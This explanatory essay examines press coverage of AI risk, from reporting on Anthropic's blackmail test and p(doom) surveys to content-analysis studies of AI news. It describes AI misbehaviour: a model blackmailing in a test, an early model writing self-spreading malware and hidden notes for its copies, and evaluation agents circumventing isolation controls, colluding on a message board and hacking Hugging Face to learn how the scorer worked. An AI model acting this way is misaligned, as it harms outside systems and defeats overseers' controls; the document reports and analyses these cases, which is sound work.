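| The company was invented | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only the emails, which it describes as being about the model's "creators" |
| The instructions stressed long-term consequences | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The model had only two options | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It preferred ethical means when it had them | Yes | Yes | No | Partly ("less drastic efforts") |
| It chose blackmail in 84% of runs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
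| Such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Shibu included both the 84% figure and the word "rare", which are compatible because they describe different things. The 84% is a share of the runs of one scenario that Anthropic had built to produce blackmail, while "rare" describes the final model's behaviour across the company's testing.

Axios also left out a qualification when it quoted Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of the model. Apollo found the model trying to write self-spreading malware and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, but added in the same sentence that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Axios ended the quotation just before those words. Near the top of its story, Axios reported that the model "can conceal intentions", which fits what Apollo found in the early version.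 But Anthropic wrote that the final version nearly always described its extreme actions openly and made no attempt to hide them.

Fox Business wrongly reported that the model's "concerning behavior" had led Anthropic to release it under stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. As Axios reported, the rating was largely about whether the model could help someone make nuclear or biological weapons.

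The reports also differed from the card in emphasis. Anthropic wrote that many of its most concerning findings involved early versions that were too ready to obey harmful instructions, including instructions to plan terrorist attacks. It said further training had largely fixed this. Fortune (2025) and Ynetnews both mentioned the problem, but after the blackmail, which fits the more familiar story of a machine turning on its makers. The BBC left the problem out.

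The Decoder reported that Claude "sometimes started showing a mind of its own" after concluding that it had escaped from Anthropic's servers. In Anthropic's published example of that test, the instructions told the model that it had already escaped and ordered it to carry on. Anthropic interpreted the result as too much deference, which is nearly the opposite of the independence The Decoder described.

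### Why the model did it

Almost every report gave the motive as self-preservation, a word Anthropic itself had used in the system card. A year later, the company's researchers favoured a different explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had taught it little about how to behave when it could take actions by itself. The model seems to have treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way an AI in science fiction would.

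They had some evidence for this. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its trained character no longer applied. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the bad behaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

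When The Next Web (2026) covered the explanation in May 2026, it pointed out that a model acting out a bad story can still do harm if it has access to somebody's email. It also repeated Anthropic's statement that the behaviour was gone from its released models, all of which had scored zero on the test since October 2025. It left out the caveats from Kutasov and colleagues, who report that Anthropic had trained two of those models directly on scenarios that resembled the test, and that one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, still misbehaved in less similar situations far more often than later models did.

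In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) blamed researchers as well as the press. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and compared studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In one of those projects, trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs made by a chimpanzee called Nim. They argue that the blackmail scenario proves a model can produce such behaviour but reveals little about how often it would do so in a less contrived setting. They also think that results in this kind of research seem alarming largely because of a menacing cover story. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and then informed it that another was better, nobody would call its wavering a threat to humanity, yet some studies of models "resisting" shutdown rest on a similar conflict between instructions.

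Retellings of a story about GPT-4 also usually leave out how the experiment was set up. In many versions, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to block computer programs, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself.

### The Hugging Face break-in

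In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, in which its models try to break into practice targets, when some of the models reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21 under the title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Readers could not tell from that title that OpenAI's models were the attackers, so in this case the news headlines were clearer than OpenAI's own title.

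They varied a good deal in tone:

- Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was the plainest.
- SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) added the idea of an escape.
- Moon (2026), in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*, an Engadget story, stressed that no person had directed the attack.
- A New York Times story appeared in Ireland as The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), above a line about the "science-fiction potential" of AI.
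- Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote in Scientific American that the agent "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement".

Five weeks later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a much fuller account. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Even the most excited early reports had told readers too little about the size of the event. An agent here is one running copy of a model, so "two of its models" is compatible with METR's figures, but Cameron's single agent is not.

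"Broke out" is fairly accurate. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* confirmed that the models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". "Escaped" is more likely to mislead, because readers may picture a program that has copied itself elsewhere and is still at large. That doesn't match METR's account, in which the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12.

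"Rogue" is partly right. OpenAI had asked its models to attack something, but not Hugging Face, and METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. But as Navaroli argued, the word leaves out the people involved. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using a message board but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. "On their own" therefore misleads about the weeks before the attack, though it describes the attack itself accurately. When the August reports came out, Fortune still used "rogue" in its headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

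The reason for the attack took longest to establish. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used a classroom comparison in which an agent found the keys to the "teacher's house", which suggests a pupil looking for the answers. METR gave a slightly different explanation. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. The attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents were especially worried about a check on how they had obtained their results, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set one up.

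A reporter should keep METR's word "seemed" when describing the agents' motives, which METR inferred largely from their written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers dispute how well such text reflects what produces a model's behaviour. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they called "often-unreliable". They did not look into the earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, a question that a story about an agent's motive does not answer.

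Other companies soon disclosed incidents of their own. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic reported four in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. CNN's headline was *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and the Indian Express's was *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

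CNN's wording doesn't specify how the model got out. "Breakout" implies that the model overcame a barrier, as OpenAI's models did. In the cases Anthropic described, people had accidentally left a way out. Both are serious but call for different remedies, so a reporter needs to know which one happened before choosing the word.

### How a survey became a 5% chance

People in AI safety use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The usual source for researchers' views as a group is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 and published in January 2024. They wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of about 15%.

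Different groups of respondents saw different questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing this outcome, with no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |

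These answers are inconsistent as a group. A catastrophe that results from losing control of AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. The mention of losing control may have made the danger easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers.

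New Scientist reported the survey as *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists*. The headline omits disempowerment, which might leave everyone alive but permanently powerless. It also makes the median of widely varying estimates sound like a shared conclusion. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Vox's headline, *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created, new study finds*, is closer to the data because it focuses on that disagreement. The survey also found that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, which could have supported a more optimistic headline.

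Scientific American's headline, by contrast, was *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. There are fair criticisms of the survey, including that nobody knows whether the 85% who didn't reply were more or less worried than those who did. But "exaggerates" implies that the correct figure is known, and it isn't. Researchers who predict a 5% chance of extinction can't check their accuracy against thousands of days, as weather forecasters can when they predict a 5% chance of rain, and averaging the researchers' guesses doesn't produce a measurement.

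### Coxon, Hubinger and Irving

In September 2026, the numbers came from individuals rather than surveys. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and began a thread on X. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces one post, which had 24 million views by then. In it, Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, but gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at above 10%.

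News coverage quickly merged the two statements. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the 10% figure to Coxon, but the summary just below it credited Hubinger. Unless Coxon gave the same number elsewhere, the headline combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and name, and dropped the word "above".

If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is evenly spread, but under that assumption, "10% by 2030" gives readers a forecast more than twice as high.

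Some other outlets handled the same material better. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten-year period and distinguished the "safety researcher" who gave the number from the "departing employee" who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) used no number. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) was at the opposite extreme. It introduced robots, and the word "reveals" presented a guess as a secret that Coxon knew.

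By September 21, the 10% figure was appearing without attribution. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a light-hearted Irish Times column about whether to pay into a pension, put the odds of people still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent". The quotation marks in the headline show that the 10% is someone's claim, but the column subtracts it from 100% as if it were calculated odds.

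Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave an even larger number in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay in Time's Ideas section (Irving, 2026). He was careful to present it as a belief, writing "I believe" before giving "about a 50% chance" that everyone dies because of the development of AI smarter than people. He mainly argued that the most basic disputes about AI safety won't be settled in time, so people have to act without settling them.

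An hour later, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* summarised the essay under a headline about a "50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity". The summary is fair in most respects. It names Irving, includes his remark that he isn't claiming precision, and sets out his argument for a pause. But it begins "TIME is reporting", although Time had published the essay as a labelled opinion piece. A reader who knows that Time checks its facts could easily suppose that it had verified the 50% estimate, which nobody can verify.

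### Four kinds of mistake

| Mistake | Example | A question that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A test reported as an event | The Decoder's headline about an engineer | Did anyone outside the test receive a threat? |
| A motive inferred from an output | Fox Business on a model that "isn't afraid" | What did the researchers change, and did the behaviour change with it? |
| A personal guess reported as a measurement | TMZ on Coxon | How would anyone find out that the number was wrong? |
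| A real event played down as hype | OpenAI's title for the Hugging Face statement | Who was harmed, and has an outsider confirmed it? |

A single story can combine several of these. Hamilton's drone story began as a thought experiment, but the society's summary described it as a test, and the drone was given a motive as the story was retold.

The last mistake is harder to find in headlines than the others, and the clearest examples come from companies and commentators. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect, Ball argued that AI destroying humanity is a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Coxon had tried to prevent this reading by writing that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives often tone down their fears for the press. It is reasonable to suspect the motives behind a forecast by somebody with shares in the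 company, but that suspicion is a bad reason to dismiss a break-in that a victim has confirmed and outsiders have investigated. The incident was also poor advertising for OpenAI, which was losing millions because of it, according to Forlini (2026) in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*.

One can take the incidents seriously without accepting the forecasts. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quoted security specialists who thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

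Some alarming coverage was right. In the first days after OpenAI's disclosure, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called it the "first autonomous agent cyber attack". Both statements look restrained next to METR's later findings. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot.

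Even the blackmail coverage contained an alarming claim that later tests supported. Aengus Lynch, an AI safety researcher, wrote on X that the behaviour was "not just Claude", and the BBC and Shibu both printed this in May 2025. The next month Fortune covered tests of 16 models from several companies, in which Anthropic found similar behaviour across the industry. This time Fortune also told readers how artificial the original test had been, calling it "a highly engineered experiment" with "only two real options".

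## What studies of published news coverage have found

To learn how the press usually covers AI, researchers use content analysis on large samples of articles rather than relying on a few famous headlines about blackmail and killer drones. They have found that talk of danger increased after ChatGPT appeared, but AGI and human extinction take up a small part of AI news wherever researchers have measured them.

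### How researchers classify the news

The articles a study selects affect all of its results. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) set out to study the news that most people see. They started with the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. Searches of the remaining 18 sites produced 15,539 articles. They removed 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, 132 articles in other languages, and 4,525 that didn't mention AI in the story itself. That left 5,846 articles about AI and 209 that mentioned only ChatGPT.

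Researchers then choose a unit to classify, such as a whole article, a sentence or a single harm that an article describes, and write rules for classifying it. Two coders who apply the rules separately should get the same answers. The raw percentage of matching answers can overstate how reliable the classifications are. If two coders each marked a random 7% of articles as mentioning human extinction, they would still agree about 87% of the time, because both would leave most articles unmarked. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so coders who guess score about 0 and coders who always agree score 1.

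Two members of Ryazanov's team classified sentences that might describe AI as human-like. They agreed on only 65% of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and 59.5% of those from after it. The one with a background in computer science tended to treat such wording as an ordinary technical term or as not human-like at all, while the other, a social scientist, more often saw a real comparison with a person.

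Software can classify more text than any team could read, and the studies below use three kinds:

- A frame parser labels the type of situation that a sentence describes. The verb "warn", for example, calls up a "Warning" frame with places for a speaker and a topic. Linguists' frames are much smaller than Entman's, and a sentence can contain several.
- A large language model can sort texts into categories that the researchers have defined for it in ordinary English.
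- A topic model starts without categories. It finds groups of words that tend to appear in similar contexts, and the researchers name each group afterwards.

Researchers check a classifier against examples that people have labelled. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

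These studies also do not show which articles people read or what they thought of them. Each article counts equally, however many people read it.

### The coverage before ChatGPT

In an early large study, Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times. They found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. They also found that the discussion was more optimistic overall after 2010. Chuan and colleagues, who studied five US newspapers, also found mostly positive coverage, as did most of the researchers whose work Ryazanov and colleagues review. Coverage began to increase steeply around 2014 to 2016. Nguyen and Hekman found that its tone became gradually more negative during the 2010s.

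Brennen, Howard and Nielsen called British coverage "an industry-led debate" in 2018 because business perspectives dominated it, while activists, academics and the general public got less attention. In 2019, Brennen and colleagues examined which AI experts appeared in US and UK news over 30 years. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, the ten most cited scholars took up 70% of the media space, women made up only 6% of the experts, and academics were at a disadvantage compared with people from industry. A few reporters were similarly prominent. Cade Metz, for example, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman collected from four outlets.

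### Three newspapers in a quiet year

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, and agreement between them (alpha) was generally above 0.80.

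The researchers count coverage as hype only if it contains extremely hopeful claims, such as a comparison between AI and the mastery of fire, and the amount of coverage is rising. A prediction that AI will kill everyone is therefore not hype by their definition, though many people would call it that. They mention "doomsday hype" as a subject for later research and say that leaving it out mattered little because their sample contained so few such predictions.

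The year they studied did not clearly meet either condition. Coverage in the three papers had fallen since its peak in 2019 but was still well above the level of the early 2010s. Few articles contained grand claims, and these were usually limited to a sentence or two connected with someone from the industry who had a stake in the product. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. The Times, for instance, called IBM's Watson system "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype and hubris".

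Whom reporters quoted was closely related to the tone.

| Group of articles | Number | Mostly about costs | Mostly about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Quoted only people invested in the AI product discussed | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Quoted invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Quoted no invested person | 41 | 71% | 12% |

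Vicsek and colleagues count university researchers as "invested" when they describe systems they built. This usefully corrects the older worry about industry sources, because a professor who needs funding can be as enthusiastic as a sales director. The articles in which activists appeared were the most critical, but there were only eight of them among the 208.

The table doesn't prove that a different source would have changed a story, because the subject could explain both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a new product will naturally call its makers, while one investigating a biased system may get no reply from them. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. In the Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only invested people still concentrated on costs, compared with 7% in the Journal.

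The most common complaint, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. About a quarter raised bias or inequality, and a similar share raised power and regulation. Only five articles mentioned a fear of massive job losses. Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present, but when reporters compared the present with the future, they usually expected AI to improve.

### More danger after November 2022

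Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The average number of AI articles in their sample rose from 132 a month to 842, just over sixfold, although they call the increase tenfold in their abstract. Some outlets had barely covered AI before the release. For example, only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months.

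The researchers ran the frame parser on all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and picked out the frames connected with danger, such as "Risky situation", "Killing" and "Theft". The share of articles with at least one of these frames rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The "Warning" frame changed most, becoming three times as common relative to all other frames.

A sentence can contain a danger frame whether it describes software that helps thieves or software that catches them. The researchers therefore read 400 of the danger sentences themselves, half from each period, to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One annotator judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the annotators found nearly the same change even though they often disagreed about other things. The percentages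 apply only to sentences that already contained a danger frame, so they do not show that two thirds of AI news presented AI as dangerous.

Much of the increase came from particular misuses, such as cheating in exams and writing convincing fraudulent emails. Vague threats, which refer to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying any, also grew, from 13% to 28% of the danger sentences by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

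Frames for leadership, which the parser attaches to titles such as "CEO" and "president", also became about 70% more common relative to other frames. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, worsened the press's existing dependence on industry sources. But they did not record who was speaking in each quotation, and some of the increase could come from politicians' titles.

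More surprisingly, they found that the share of sentences in which AI thinks, believes or speaks fell from 3.22% to 2.33% after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, more than a fifth of these sentences repeated one cliché about image generators, reporting what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70, for example. Afterwards, sentences about what chatbots "said" became more common. The number of sentences describing AI in human terms still rose from 190 to 1,011 because there was so much more AI news, so an ordinary newspaper reader would have seen them much more often.

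Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused all of these changes. Their second period also includes the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, which gave reporters a reason to write "warn" regardless of their own views on chatbots. The period ends on May 31, a day after the 22-word statement on extinction risk, so it includes almost none of the reaction to that statement.

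### Which harms the news describes

Allaham and colleagues covered a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024, and 27 countries. Of the 42,853 articles whose text they could retrieve, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 16,312 that described at least one negative effect of AI. It then wrote a one-sentence summary of each effect, 47,731 in all. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into types of risk, with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.97, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

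GPT-4o was much less reliable than the people. Its average F1 score was 0.60, so the researchers reported only the six of the 12 types of risk for which it found at least 70% of the real cases.

- Societal risks, such as lost jobs and manipulated elections, appeared in 50.6% of the articles that described a harm.
- Legal and rights-related risks, including breaches of privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%.
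- Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI or suffering emotional harm from it, appeared in 14.2%.
- Content safety risks, such as sexual deepfakes and abusive messages, appeared in 8.3%.
- Existential risks appeared in 7.2%.
- Environmental risks appeared in 1.9%.

One article can describe several kinds of harm, so the figures don't add up to 100%. The list is also incomplete as a ranking of what the press worries about, because the researchers dropped some types of harm. One of these concerned structure and power, and the results don't show where it would have ranked.

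A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared coverage in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time the researchers used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did far better with these categories, scoring 0.90 on a test of 300 summaries.

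The largest category in the United States and South Africa was "socioeconomic and environmental" harm, which appeared in 37.3% of the U.S. articles and 44.6% of the South African ones. In the other four countries, it was misuse by malicious people, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. These rankings depend on how the categories are defined. Environmental harm came last in the 27-country study, but here it shares a category with unemployment and inequality, so the category's high rank does not show that environmental harm was one of the press's main concerns.

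The researchers also sorted 7,893 articles from 69 US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets gave more of their coverage than left-leaning outlets to malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and to discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). But the two groups reported different kinds of discrimination. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a faulty face recognition match.

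### Topics and narratives

Anthis and colleagues built their topic model from 371,312 English-language newspaper articles published between January 2018 and June 2024. They searched for "artificial intelligence" but also for terms such as "bot", "big data" and "autonomous vehicle", so the results included many stories about driverless taxis and smart speakers. Long articles often cover several subjects, so the researchers kept only the text within two sentences of a search term, an average of 84 words per article. They also built a model from posts by verified Twitter accounts.

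The newspaper topics the researchers list are mostly practical, such as computer chips, surgery, customer service, the Hollywood strike and repetitive office work. Compared with Twitter, the newspapers gave more space to the components of AI systems and less to social issues. The researchers themselves named one newspaper topic "X-risk Campaigns", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Its closest words include "doomsday", "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop", which seem to fit the campaign against killer robots at least as well as a warning about superintelligence. The topic they call "Existential Risk", whose closest words include "singularity" and "wipe out", came from Twitter.

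Topic models are good at finding subjects that researchers had not thought to look for, but they reveal little about a writer's opinion of a subject. An article that ridicules doomsday predictions uses much the same words as one that makes them.

Gilardi and colleagues examined the volume and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives about it, according to a summary by Anthis and colleagues. The narratives centre on existential risk, "effective accelerationism" (the view that AI development should go faster), immediate harms to society, and an attempt to balance the different risks. These categories separate two kinds of alarm that a count of negative words would combine. Someone who fears biased hiring software and someone who fears extinction may both write gloomy articles but disagree about which problem deserves attention. Allaham and colleagues cite Gilardi's work among earlier research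 that found little evidence of the news media adopting a doomsday narrative.

### A close reading of Swedish opinion pages

Small studies cover less so that people can read every text. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 that used the term but judged only 74 to be really about AI. A keyword search would have counted one of the rejected pieces, on military research, which mentioned AI once in a list of useful technologies.

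Three native speakers (an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist) divided the 74 pieces among themselves. They summarized each piece in one sentence and recorded whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. The team had briefly tried using a language model to assign these risk categories and found it unreliable.

Academics wrote 31 of the pieces, company representatives 15 and politicians 14. Most of the others came from nongovernmental organisations. Academics were more prominent here than in Brennen's earlier study, which found that industry led the debate, but the comparison is loose because Brennen studied British news and this study covers Swedish opinion pages. Newspapers invite outsiders to write opinion pieces, and academics may have more time and practice.

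Bruinsma and colleagues found a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, although their paper opens by observing that much media attention had moved to long-term risks since the pause letter. Prominent Swedes also emphasized long-term risks, including Max Tegmark, who started the letter, and the mathematician Olle Häggström.

The study's categories make the result harder to apply to AI safety. "Long-term" covers both hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence, so it combines how distant a danger is with how large it is. A writer who expected a catastrophe within three years would still count as "long-term". The AP's advice about "far-off futures" also mixes the two.

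### Why some researchers find hype and others find caution

| Study | Period | Outlets | What the researchers classified | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three leading US dailies | Whole articles mainly about AI | Little hype, more disappointment |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 31, 2022 to May 31, 2023 | 18 popular free sites | Sentences that mention AI | More danger after ChatGPT |
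| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | National outlets, mostly free | Harms described in articles | Mostly societal and legal risks |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 2000 to October 2023 | Leading Swedish papers | Opinion pieces about AI | More emphasis on short-term risks |

The periods that Vicsek and Ryazanov studied overlap by only a month, so their results don't conflict. The press could have been mildly disappointed with AI in early 2022 and alarmed by it in early 2023.

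The outlets sampled differ just as much. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription sites, including two of Vicsek's three newspapers. Neither study can show whether the same newspaper changed its tone. "Right-leaning" also means different things in different samples. In Vicsek's sample, it refers to the Wall Street Journal, the most favourable to AI of the three papers. In the US part of the six-country study, it refers to outlets that publish free articles and that Media Bias/Fact Check places furthest to the right.

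A study's results can depend on which articles or sentences it counts. Vicsek's coders considered an article only if AI appeared in its title or first paragraph. Ryazanov's parser picked up any sentence that mentioned AI, including a passing remark in a story about schools. Allaham's percentages cover only articles that describe a harm, so they can't show whether coverage as a whole was favourable. Vicsek and colleagues mention another researcher's preprint that found mostly positive coverage even after ChatGPT's release. That is compatible with Ryazanov's results, since more than half of the later articles contained no danger frame.

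Definitions matter most for stories about AI safety, as Vice's headline about the simulated drone that "Kills Human Operator" shows. Ryazanov's parser would probably find a "Killing" frame and count the headline as danger. The 27-country study could count the story as existential risk, because that category includes loss of control that leads to war. The six-country study would more likely put it under failures of AI systems. Vicsek's coders would record a cost and no hype, because the headline promises no great benefit. The story was still hype in the everyday sense, because the test it described never took place. None of these methods would have detected that, because they don't check whether an article is true.

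### AGI, superintelligence and extinction

Only Ryazanov and colleagues counted mentions of AGI. They found 15 articles mentioning it in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 100 in the six months after, about 1.9% of AI articles in both periods, though they had expected the share to rise. So danger became more prominent in AI news, but AGI did not. Their frame counts are consistent with this, since words for catastrophe did not become more common relative to other words even as warnings tripled. They may have missed some articles that discuss AGI without using the term "AI".

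Vicsek and colleagues report that AGI and superintelligence were "almost absent" from the three newspapers, and that reporters who used the terms tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Only a few articles mentioned threats to humanity's existence. But a June 2022 Washington Post column about LaMDA, the chatbot in the Lemoine story, suggested that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern".

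The best figure for coverage of existential risk comes from Allaham and colleagues, who placed 7.2% of the articles that describe some harm in this category, or roughly 1,200 articles. That is a little under 3% of all the AI articles whose text they retrieved. The category is broader than extinction, since it also includes loss of control over AI and systems whose aims conflict with human interests.

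Existential risk accounted for 9.0% of the harm articles in Europe and about the same in the Middle East, compared with 6.7% in North America. Right-wing outlets mentioned it more than left-wing ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). The highest figure, 23.1% for right-wing outlets in Oceania, deserves little weight because Allaham and colleagues say their sample from that region includes very little from such outlets. Three articles out of 13 would produce that percentage.

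The six-country study has no separate figure for existential risk, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category appeared in 20.0% of the US articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. Neither number measures the share of news about AI catastrophe, because the category also covers unreliable chatbots. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning US outlets' coverage in this category tended to be about problems of that kind, such as ChatGPT safety rules that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or extinction.

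Bruinsma and colleagues did not separate existential threats from other long-term risks, and Anthis and colleagues list no newspaper topics about AGI or superintelligence. No study covered here counts superintelligence separately.

These small shares don't show whether the press gives extinction too much or too little attention, because that depends on how likely and how serious the danger is, which article counts don't measure. A small share can also amount to many articles. If AI coverage grows sixfold and AGI stays at 1.9% of it, the number of articles on AGI will also grow about sixfold.

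The shares may also be out of date. None of these researchers classified an article published after October 2024, so their figures leave out coverage of the Hugging Face break-in and the announcement of an "AGI era". Anyone who repeats the counts for late 2026 will need new search terms, because a search for "super intelligence" would now return federal announcements about ordinary software, and a search for "AI" could miss those announcements.

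## What reporters and their critics say about the coverage

Reporters and critics argue about how many articles about AGI there should be and whether the existing ones are any good, which can't be determined by counting articles. Some think newsrooms are ignoring a possible catastrophe, and others think newsrooms have frightened people about an imaginary one.

### Neglect, and the comparison with climate change

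Shakeel Hashim fears that newsrooms are making the same mistake with AGI that they made with climate change. In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025 written for Nieman Lab, he said that most journalists at the time met the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff". The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that people were changing the climate and that the results could be catastrophic. Hashim argues that journalists then spent decades presenting climate change as a debate between two sides, and that the public and politicians took the danger too lightly as a result.

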